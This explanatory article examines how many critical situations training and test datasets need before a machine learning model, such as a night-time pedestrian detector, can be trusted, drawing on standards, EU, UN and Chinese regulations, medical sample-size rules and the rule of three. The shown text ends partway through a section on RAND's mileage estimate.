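# How many critical situations must a dataset contain before a machine learning model can be trusted?

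## What "how many" means: critical situations, datasets and trust

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such models now brake cars, read medical scans and answer questions from the public, including dangerous ones. Engineers train a model on one dataset, or collection of examples, and test it on another. Most examples in both are ordinary, and usually only a few are critical situations, in which a mistake could injure or kill somebody. The people who build, test and regulate these systems disagree about how many critical situations a dataset must contain before good results on it justify relying on the model.

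In cars that brake automatically for pedestrians, a model searches each picture from a forward-facing camera for people, and when it finds someone in the car's path, other software applies the brakes. According to *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, cars with this feature hit pedestrians 27% less often overall than cars without it, but the feature made no difference on unlit roads at night. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, as IIHS noted in *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). Newer cars do better in the dark. If a manufacturer wants a detector that works on unlit roads, how many night-time pedestrians must its datasets contain?

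### Three questions in one

The manufacturer needs enough cases for the model to learn from, enough to test it with, and enough different kinds of case. A dataset can meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two.

Night-time training images are scarce. In EuroCity Persons, a public set of street images with pedestrians labelled, daytime images far outnumber night ones. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to turn labelled day images into artificial night ones. One detector trained on all the real night images had a miss rate of 14%, averaged over a range of false-alarm settings. It had the same miss rate when trained on one-fifth as many real images plus the artificial ones. A second detector had a miss rate of 17% with the mixed set and 16% with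 all the real images. So the number of real night scenes a model needs depends on what else it learns from. Engineers usually estimate this number with a learning curve. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes, they plot accuracy against the amount of training data, extend the curve to the accuracy they want, and read off the amount of data needed.

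The test set needs its own count of critical situations, because a weak detector can pass a small test by luck. A detector that misses an average of one in fifty pedestrians at night has a two-in-three chance of detecting all twenty in a test of twenty.

A dataset can contain many trials but few kinds of situation. *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* analyses 5,894 braking trials on 212 vehicles, by day and by night, but covers few situations beyond those named in its title. Thousands more such trials would not show how the cars respond to a child or to somebody in a reflective jacket. When the American motoring association AAA tested cars in the dark, high-visibility clothing made some systems stop detecting the pedestrian altogether, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night,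 AAA finds*. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), a comparison of eight pedestrian detectors, reports a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults. It also reports a gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians that was negligible by day (0.15%) but grew to 3.16% at night.

### Situations, scenarios and operating conditions

A *critical situation* is one in which a wrong output from the model could lead to serious harm. One example is a pedestrian crossing an unlit road forty metres ahead of a self-driving car. In medicine, it might be a scan showing an early tumour, and for a language model, a request for help making a poison.

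Engineers usually describe situations as *scenarios*, which are accounts of how a scene unfolds over time. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) defined three levels of detail for them in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. A functional scenario is a statement in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian crosses a country road from the left". A logical scenario gives ranges for the quantities involved, such as a walking speed of 1 to 4 metres per second and a distance of 10 to 100 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example a speed of 2 metres per second, a distance of 40 metres and a path straight across the road.

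The count depends heavily on how specifically the scenarios are described. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe a pedestrian-braking system they built, SMIRK, which is openly published and runs in a driving simulator. For one functional scenario, a pedestrian crossing from the left, they combined four speeds, seven angles and ten distances into 280 concrete scenarios. With crossings from the right, walks along the road and eight different human figures, they had 4,928. Halving the steps between values would have produced several times as many without adding a new kind of event. Researchers therefore often count *situation types* instead, which are groups of scenarios they treat as alike, such as "pedestrian crosses at night". The total then depends on how finely they divide the groups.

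*Operating conditions* are the range of conditions that a system is designed for. In driving, the standard term is operational design domain, or ODD. SMIRK's ODD covers only clear daylight with the sun overhead, on a country road, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian. Its dataset therefore needs no night-time pedestrians, but its makers can also claim less, because good results in daylight don't justify using the system after dark.

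Within the operating conditions some situations come up daily and others once in a career. The *operational profile* records how often each occurs when the system is in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use it as a set of weights. If a share *w* of all encounters belongs to a given type, and the system fails in a fraction *f* of those, then

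overall failure rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If a driver encounters 10% of pedestrians at night, the overall miss rate is 0.95%. If a night-shift driver encounters half of them at night, the same model in the same car has a miss rate of 2.75%, nearly three times as high.

A tester must also choose two numbers in advance. The *tolerated failure rate* is the highest acceptable rate of failure per mile, per case or per critical situation. SMIRK's designers, for example, allowed their detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted image by image. *Confidence* is one minus the largest chance that a system worse than the tolerated rate would pass the test. At 95% confidence, such a system would pass at most one time in twenty. People often misread this property of the test as a 95% probability that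 the car is safe.

### Why training data and test data need different justifications

Training data only has to produce a good model, so a team may use a far larger share of night scenes than real driving contains, or generate them on a computer, and testing will show whether it worked. Adding night scenes makes sense because, as the National Academies explain, learning methods tend to reach a low average error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. A model trained on night scenes only in their natural proportion may well be least accurate at night.

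A flaw in the test data may go unnoticed until the cars are on the road. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect test data. Borg and colleagues went further than many. They trained SMIRK's detector on three of the simulator's eight human figures, used two more for tests during development, and kept the last three, including the only child, for a final check by engineers who had taken no part in building the model. If the same figures had appeared in all three sets, a high score might have meant only that the detector had memorised them.

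That final check used 208,884 images from 1,888 scripted runs, 1,848 with a pedestrian and 40 with geometric shapes. At ten images a second, each run supplied about 110 of them. Two images a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in one will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. Statistical claims rest on *independent cases*, whose outcomes do not depend on one another. The number of independent cases in SMIRK's check is therefore much closer to 1,888 than to 208,884. For some purposes it is lower still, and there were only three independent cases for testing whether the detector copes with people it has never seen.

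The average also hid a weak spot. Within 50 metres, the detector on its own missed the pedestrian in 0.18% of images, but it missed 165 (16%) of the 1,031 pedestrians who were just entering or leaving the picture. The total number of misses within 50 metres was also 165, which suggests that practically all the close-range failures were in this group.

Some tests exist to find faults and others to decide whether a system is fit for release. Zhao and colleagues point out that the release decision depends on the operational profile, which fault-finding typically ignores. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) focuses on fault-finding. Sahu and Carlan call a test dataset "good" if it confronts the system with problematic inputs, and they expect measured performance to drop on such inputs. A score on that kind of dataset helps engineers repair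 the model, but it doesn't estimate how often the car will fail on an ordinary night. Sahu and Carlan also observe that the field has no generally accepted definition of adequate test data.

### Rare and critical are different properties

Writers on automated driving often treat critical situations and rare ones as the same thing. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) defines a safety-critical scenario by an actual or narrowly avoided collision, then gives "corner case" and "long-tail event" as other common names for it. But a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at dusk is common in cities and can end in a death, while a hot-air balloon over the motorway is rare and gives the car no reason to brake. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that a new kind of road user need not be rare, and that normal values can combine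 into a rare situation, such as high speed, poor visibility and a sharp turn at once.

A manufacturer that sends out cars to collect unusual night pictures may thus get few critical ones. Rarity is a separate problem because of what statisticians call a heavy tail, where very many situation types are each very rare but together common. A dataset can then lack most of the dangerous types, each of which would rarely turn up.

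For the arithmetic of risk, it helps to keep frequency and failure apart. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses one number for how often obstacles appear and another for the chance that the perception system misses one, and sets its limit on the product. Even a miss is often harmless. For motorway driving, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) takes the share of driving in each of three speed ranges and multiplies it by the chance that a potentially dangerous traffic situation is present:

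0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 ≈ 0.199

On this estimate, only about a fifth of severe perception errors can lead to a vehicle failure. The calculation assumes that misses are equally likely at every speed, which may not hold. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) note in *The missing link* that distance matters too, since failing to see a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but benign when it is far away. They define a hazardous misperception as a sequence of errors together with a driving scenario in which that sequence leads to a crash, so an error in a single frame need not count.

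Whether a situation is critical also depends on the system being tested. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, describe an automated car on a two-lane highway that moves into a gap between two cars in the next lane. One version of the software comes too close to one of them, so the recorded case exposes a fault. A second version keeps larger safety distances and stays behind the car in front instead of changing lanes, so the same case is harmless and doesn't test lane changes. Hauer and colleagues conclude that testers have to generate new cases for every version.

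Night-time braking has the same difficulty. If an update makes the car slow down on unlit roads, many of last year's near misses would no longer be near misses. The recorded images keep some value, since the detector should still find the pedestrian in them, but the old count of critical cases no longer applies. There are also collisions that no detector could prevent. In 25 simulated runs, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first possible moment every time but still hit the pedestrian in two runs, so more training images would not have helped. In one of those two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second.

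### What it would take to trust the model

For the purpose of counting critical situations, a model is trustworthy when someone can justify the claim that, under stated conditions, its failures stay below a stated rate or the system meets a stated safety goal. An example of the first kind of claim is that, on dry, unlit roads at up to 70 km/h, the car fails to brake for fewer than one in a thousand pedestrians in its path. Salay and colleagues formalize this as an upper limit on the probability that a perception error leads to a crash, assuming the rest of the car works as designed. SMIRK's top-level requirement is a safety goal: the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "only if" considerably widens the set of critical situations, because unnecessary hard braking can also kill. The dataset should therefore also include empty roads with misleading shadows.

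Researchers and engineers disagree about what would justify the claim that a model can be trusted. Some calculate how many independent cases are needed from the tolerated failure rate and the required confidence. Others care more about variety and ask for coverage, the share of listed situation types or combinations of conditions that a dataset contains. A third group prefers to search for or simulate the cases most likely to make the model fail, rather than wait for them to occur in traffic. Many safety engineers think that no dataset is enough by itself. They treat test results as one part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

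## What standards, regulators and medical conventions ask for

None of the main standards and laws on automated driving, aviation or medical devices sets a general minimum number of critical situations for a dataset. Some set an acceptable rate of deaths and some list situations a vehicle must handle, but under most of them, the developer proposes how much evidence is enough and an assessor accepts or rejects the proposal. Medical statisticians have come closest to an accepted number, with rules of thumb such as "ten events per variable", but many of them now advise against using that rule.

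### Standards for carmakers

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with accidents that happen although nothing has broken. A working camera and working software may still fail to recognise a pedestrian in the dark. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps the standard prescribes. The manufacturer identifies hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason, and decides how much risk may remain. It then turns that decision into a validation target, a result the tests must deliver. The tests must cover known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example by exploratory driving or by running a fleet for a long time. After release, the manufacturer must keep checking whether its risk estimate was right.

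ISO 21448 requires "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space" but doesn't give a figure for "sufficient" or set an acceptable level of risk. Instead, it lists several principles from which a manufacturer may derive its own limit. For example, one principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use, another requires it to prevent more harm than it causes, and a third requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably possible. These principles could lead to quite different limits for night-time braking. A system that prevents a few pedestrian deaths and causes almost no rear-end collisions does more good than harm, but a better camera may reasonably be able to reduce the risk much further. Since the amount of testing depends on the limit, two companies could both comply with the standard and collect very different numbers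 of examples of pedestrians at night. An annex works through the calculation for one braking system, but only as an example.

The manufacturer itself argues that the risk is acceptable, and that argument is the basis for recommending release. But Sahu and Carlan point out that ISO 21448 requires datasets to approximate the real world well without explaining in practical terms how to collect them.

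ISO filled part of this gap in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers handle a dataset much as engineers handle a component. They write safety requirements for the data, analyse how gaps in the data could lead to harm, check the dataset against the requirements and maintain it after release. A requirement for night-time braking might list the distances, clothing and street lighting that the images have to include. The developer must still decide how many images of each are enough and justify that number.

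A draft of another ISO document, ISO/TS 5083, came closer to specifying an amount. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it suggested that level 3 driving automation systems need about as much real-world test driving as current level 2 systems. At level 2 the car steers and brakes but the driver must supervise it all the time, while at level 3 the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over.

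That suggestion defines one unstated quantity in terms of another, and it is hard to defend on safety grounds. If a level 2 car fails to detect a pedestrian at night, the driver should be watching the road and may still brake, whereas the driver of a level 3 car may be reading. One would therefore expect the level 3 car to need more evidence. Betschinske and colleagues explain that nobody asks for it because the method that yields a test distance for level 2 yields an unachievable one for higher levels. The draft figure looks like a concession to how far companies can practically drive. The final version came out in May 2025, according to the British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025). BSI describes it as guidance for level 3 and level 4 systems, with an exemption for systems that were already in use or under development.

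UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case that addresses long lists of topics, and an independent assessor to check it. The standard sets no pass mark. A developer whose test data contains no night-time pedestrians would have to explain why, and the assessor would decide whether the explanation is adequate.

### The law on driverless vehicles

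These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Companies do need official approval to sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs that approval, contains many numbers.

In a footnote, the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative limit for bringing such vehicles to market. That is one death in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of non-stop driving by one vehicle. The Commission based the figure on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle brings no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The footnote does not specify how many hours, kilometres or critical situations a manufacturer needs to demonstrate that the vehicle stays below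 the limit.

The regulation also sets how difficult a situation the vehicle must be able to handle. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If the pedestrian is hidden until late, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. When another road user cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if it has enough warning. The minimum is 1.64 seconds before impact when the vehicle is closing at 60 km/h and carries no standing or unbelted passengers. The cut-in limits apply in all environmental conditions, including darkness.

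These figures set the limits of the required ability, but not how many crossings, or how many kinds of pedestrian, a company must test to show convincingly that the vehicle has it. The list of scenarios is a minimum. Manufacturers must add others to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations", and they may not simply copy the values already in their databases. For example, a manufacturer can't stop testing at 12 km/h just because the fastest pedestrian in its dataset ran at that speed.

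The regulation requires a manufacturer to show that its system adds no risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The imaginary detector in the previous section, which missed 0.95% of all pedestrians but 5% of those at night, might pass an overall limit of 1%. It could still fail on night-time crossings if human drivers do better there. The manufacturer therefore needs enough evidence for each scenario separately, which probably takes far more critical cases than an overall limit would.

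The approval authority, a national body, judges whether all this is enough. Its assessors carry out spot checks and look for "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios. They may set minimum coverage thresholds for judging test results, but the regulation does not specify or require any. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has issued technical guidance on scenario coverage and safety targets.

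The EU's definition of a critical scenario also mixes rarity with danger. It includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, as well as system shortcomings that lead to emergency operation. A company could therefore fill its critical category with unusual events and treat everyday dangers as normal traffic, although separate rules on pedestrians reduce this problem where pedestrians are involved.

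In March 2026 the European Commission added a more concrete list for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver has left. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited sales of such cars, which until then had been capped at 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. Testers must place an object in the car's path in up to eight positions, depending on the car park, including behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to.

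This comes closer to a fixed count than anything else in the EU's rules on driverless vehicles, and it is possible because a car park is a limited environment and the car may not exceed 30 km/h. But the manufacturer specifies the size of that smallest road user. A company whose system can detect a standing child but not a crawling one would test with the standing child unless the authority objected. The authority can object, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios.

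### The new UN and Chinese rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is known as Regulation 185. It takes effect in January 2027, though countries that belong to the underlying treaty can still opt out, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

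Regulation 185 is built around a safety case. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The UN's Global Technical Regulation on the same systems takes the same approach. It does not prescribe a single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. A session report on the website GlobalAutoRegs records Japan's representative describing both drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria.

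The regulation makes coverage a legal requirement. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how its scenarios give reasonable coverage of the operating conditions and their boundaries, and must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. They can reject the evidence if it leaves out foreseeable conditions.

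So a manufacturer that forgot about unlit roads would now have a legal problem. But the manufacturer still chooses how to measure coverage. One company might divide its operating conditions into 50 situation types and test all of them, while another might list 5,000 and test 90%. The first would report higher coverage, though the second would very likely know more about its car. An experienced assessor would recognize that the two percentages aren't comparable, but the regulation depends on having such assessors in every country that grants approvals.

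Under the regulation, assessors have to judge the combined coverage of three kinds of test, including road testing. Mileage will no longer be enough without a record of what happened during the drive, but a company that drives a million kilometres on unlit roads and records every pedestrian has plenty of evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that "miles driven is not evidence", which is stricter than the paragraphs it quotes.

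China has chosen a similar structure with more official testing. Its first mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, appeared on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes three layers of requirements: manufacturers must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and keep a safety file; the system must drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human driver; and inspectors review the file and run confirmation tests.

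None of those layers sets a minimum number of critical situations in the data. The confirmation tests follow set procedures from separate Chinese standards for track, road and simulation testing. The track standard, GB/T 41798-2022, specifies test methods and the conditions for passing (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022*). A fixed track test makes it easy to compare cars, but it can cover only a few situations, and manufacturers know them in advance. That is presumably why the inspectors also read the safety file.

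Some Chinese cities set minimum amounts of prior testing. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Jiangmen requires a minimum of testing and demonstration before a company may run paid automated rides, and the Pingshan district of Shenzhen has thresholds that rise in stages. Companies must meet these minimums to move to the next stage of a trial, but a car can gain the required experience on quiet afternoons, without encountering any pedestrians after dark.

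### Aviation, the AI Act and medical devices

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define the model's own operating conditions, including ranges for quantities such as brightness or viewing angle. Applicants must then show that their data are complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole range of conditions, while representative data contain those conditions in roughly the proportions that occur in use. A dataset for spotting runways could therefore be representative and still contain almost no landings in fog, if such landings are rare in use.

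EASA also expects applicants to quantify how much worse the model might perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Statistical learning theory provides formulas for a guaranteed limit on this gap, based partly on the size of the dataset. For large neural networks, however, the classical formulas often give limits too loose to be useful. The applicant proposes the method, and EASA decides whether to accept it.

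The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many other high-risk uses. Under Article 10, data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must assess how much data they need and identify gaps that prevent compliance. The article sets no quantity and has no separate requirement for dangerous cases. The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on dataset quality, prEN 18284, to specify these requirements in more detail. For many of the listed uses, developers check their own compliance, so they are the first to judge whether their data is sufficiently representative. Article 10 largely does not apply to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own legislation.

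In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI before it goes on sale. Its guidance for software that marks suspicious areas on scans recommends a study large enough to support the performance the company claims. The guidance allows companies to enrich the study by adding extra patients who have the disease. If one scan in 200 shows a cancer, a company would need about 20,000 ordinary scans to find 100 cancers, so enrichment saves a lot of time. Enrichment doesn't by itself distort the estimate of the share of cancers the software finds, provided that the added cancers resemble those in ordinary practice. However, it changes the share of alarms that are correct, so the company has to recalculate that figure for normal conditions.

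Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested a system that detects eye damage in people with diabetes without a doctor's involvement. Of 819 patients with usable results, 198 had the form of the disease that the system was meant to detect. The system found 173 of them, or 87%, against a target of 85% set in advance. The FDA authorised the system that year. With only 198 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true detection rate could have been a little below the target.

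### Medicine's event counts

In the trial, the number of patients with the disease mattered more than the total of 819. Medical statisticians have long based rules on this principle. They call each case of the outcome they want to predict, such as a death, an *event*, and each piece of information used to predict it a *variable*. The best-known rule is to have at least ten events per variable. By this rule, a model that predicts death after heart surgery from eight measurements would need at least 80 deaths in its data, regardless of how many patients survived.

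The rule owes much of its authority to a simulation by Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996). They started with a trial of 673 heart patients, 252 of whom died, and a model with seven variables. They then generated samples with 25 down to two deaths per variable and refitted the model to each. The results were reliable with ten or more deaths per variable. With fewer, the estimated effects became inaccurate and the confidence intervals unreliable.

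That was one trial and one kind of model, logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the sum into a probability. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007) ran a larger set of simulations and found that serious problems were uncommon with five to nine events per variable. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) found no rationale for requiring ten events per variable. They showed that earlier studies had disagreed partly because they differed in how they handled samples in which the variables predict the outcome perfectly. They also found that the number of events per variable was, on its own, a poor guide to how well a model would do.

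The rule of ten events per variable has a more basic flaw when applied to machine learning, because it is unclear what counts as a variable. A pedestrian detector takes in millions of pixels and adjusts millions of internal weights. If each weight counted, a network with 20 million of them would need 200 million pedestrians, far more than detectors need in practice. Counting only the few features that matter to a human would reduce the requirement to a few dozen pedestrians, which is too few. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (2014), van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg compared logistic regression with more flexible methods, such as neural networks and random forests, on medical data. The flexible methods could need more than ten times as many events per variable as logistic regression before their results became stable.

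Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005) recommended testing an existing model on new patients with at least 100 events and 100 non-events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2016) drew repeated samples of different sizes from a large set of patient records and recommended at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. With fewer than 100, the measured performance varied too much from sample to sample. The 100-event minimum is the easiest number in this section to apply to driving, where it would mean 100 independent encounters with pedestrians at night. But it comes from models that estimate a patient's risk, and it doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake.

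Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the rule of ten with a calculation for each model. The researcher works out the sample size needed to meet four requirements, such as estimating the average risk accurately and keeping the model from fitting the quirks of its own data, and then uses the largest of the four results. For the problem of fitting quirks, which statisticians call overfitting, the formula is

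*n* = *P* / ((*S* − 1) × ln(1 − *R*² / *S*))

Here *n* is the number of patients and *P* is the number of quantities the model must estimate, which is roughly the number of variables. *S* is usually 0.9, which limits overfitting to about 10%. *R*² is the share of the variation between patients that the researcher expects the model to explain.

Suppose a model has 20 variables and one patient in ten has the outcome. If the expected *R*² is 0.10, the formula requires about 1,700 patients, of whom 170 have the outcome, or 8.5 events per variable. If the expected *R*² is 0.05, it requires about 3,500 patients and 350 events, or 17.5 per variable. The rule of ten requires 200 events in both cases, which is slightly more than necessary in the first and far too few in the second.

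Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) did the same for testing, where the required number depends on how precisely the researcher wants to estimate each measure of performance. Journals have moved in this direction too. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on reporting prediction models, authors should justify their sample size, but the guideline sets no minimum. The newer method requires researchers to guess in advance how well the model will do. They can usually base the guess on earlier models for the same disease, but someone building the first detector of its kind has less evidence to use. If the guess is too optimistic, the sample will be too small.

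### What 140 cases can show

A simpler calculation is common in studies of diagnostic tests. It concerns *sensitivity*, the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly identifies. Suppose a team expects its model to find 90% of early tumours and wants to know the true figure to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The standard formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

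where *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.05,

*n* = 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.0025 ≈ 138

so the team needs about 140 patients with a tumour. If one patient in a hundred has one, it must examine about 14,000 people or look for tumours in the archives. The same arithmetic applies to a braking system and 140 independent pedestrians on unlit roads.

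Suppose the model finds 126 of the 140 tumours. Its sensitivity is then probably between 85% and 95%, or between 84% and 94% with a slightly better formula. This estimate is fairly precise, but its precision doesn't determine whether missing 14 tumours is acceptable. It may be acceptable if the model only provides a second opinion after a radiologist's own reading. For a car driving in the dark, failing to see one in ten pedestrians would be unacceptable.

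The formula can also mislead, because it makes better systems appear to need less testing. If the team expects a sensitivity of 99% and keeps the margin at 5 points, the formula gives only 16 cases. At that size the approximation behind it is no longer reliable, and a single miss would lower the measured sensitivity to 94%. The formula treats 5 points as an acceptable margin even here, although a drop from 99% to 94% means six times as many missed tumours. A team that cares about harm has to base its sample size on the failure rate it can tolerate.

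The margin of error also covers only the chance variation in which 140 patients were sampled. It is valid only if they came at random from the people on whom doctors will use the model. If all 140 scans came from one hospital with one type of scanner, it applies only to that hospital. If three of the 140 patients had a rare and aggressive tumour that the model always misses, the overall result would still look good. To estimate the sensitivity for that tumour as precisely, the team would need a similar calculation and a separate sample, and it could do this only for tumours it had thought of.

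### Adequate test data since 2024

Sahu and Carlan wrote in 2024 that there was no generally accepted definition of adequate test data for machine learning, and proposed one. On their definition, a test dataset is adequate if it uncovers faults in every class that the engineers have identified as safety-critical. Whether a dataset counts as adequate therefore depends on which classes the engineers list and which measures of data quality they use to search for faults. Sahu and Carlan leave the choice of measures for later research, but they observe that in practice developers use those for which they have software or experience.

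Their finding still holds. ISO/PAS 8800 has since given engineers an orderly way to write dataset requirements, and Regulation 185 obliges manufacturers to define and defend a coverage target, but neither contains a definition that two companies would have to apply in the same way. In 2025 Betschinske and colleagues found no widely accepted agreement on how much testing is generally necessary, even for the older method of counting distance. In November 2026 China published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles for comment, and seven governments and blocs, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed further work on Regulation 185, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

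Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, discussed the safety of self-driving cars with a Chinese business news outlet in October 2026, four months after the UN vote (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*). He argued that engineers of conventional software have a mature theory of coverage, with which they can show that their tests include all the possible dangerous situations. Nobody has built such a theory for self-driving cars, he said, and without one he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He dismissed claims based on ten billion miles of simulated driving. Sifakis advises a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing its own robotaxis, but his objection applies to that company as much as to its rivals.

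Sifakis's test is much stricter than the UN regulation, which requires reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions. A manufacturer can meet this requirement for night-time pedestrians by listing the kinds it can think of and testing each one. Sifakis asks for grounds to believe the list is complete.

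## The view that the number follows from the tolerated failure rate

Statisticians who work on reliability reply to Sifakis that testers don't need a complete list of the types of critical situation. If a tester draws critical situations at random from real use, types that nobody thought of will appear in the sample about as often as they do in practice. The required sample size can then be calculated from the tolerated failure rate and the desired confidence, and the calculation is the same for a braking system, a cancer detector or a chatbot.

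### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of critical situations, and the cases are independent. It handles one case correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants a model at the tolerated rate to get through only rarely, with a probability of at most α, which is one minus the confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, gives

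*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(α) / *p*

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/*p* cases without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hospital that tolerates one missed tumour in 100 needs a model that finds 300 tumours in a row, or 3,000 if it tolerates only one miss in 1,000. The multiplier is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Unlike the formula for sensitivity in the previous section, this one doesn't make better models appear to need less testing.

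If the model fails once, the tester needs more cases. When failures are rare, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *np*. The probability of at most one failure is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which falls to 0.05 when λ is 4.74, so the tester needs about 4.7/*p* cases. With two failures the tester needs 6.3/*p*, and with three 7.8/*p*. For a tolerated rate of 5% and 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with controllers that learn by trial and error, gives 45 trials with no failure, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

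The tester has to decide how many failures to allow before the test begins. Suppose a team plans for 3/*p* cases, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7/*p* cases, passing the model if it fails no more. A model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model that fails at half the tolerated rate has only a 22% chance of passing a test of 3/*p* cases. To raise that chance to 80%, the tester would have to allow twelve failures and run about 19/*p* cases. The rule of three therefore gives a minimum number of cases, and only a model much better than required is likely to pass with that few. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the rule to laser-based object detection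 in cars, calls the bound "necessary, not sufficient" for the same reason. It adds that a few recordings with many errors can be enough to show that a detector does *not* meet its limit.

### RAND's miles and the braking example in ISO 21448

The best-known use of the formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. When the report was published, Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles.

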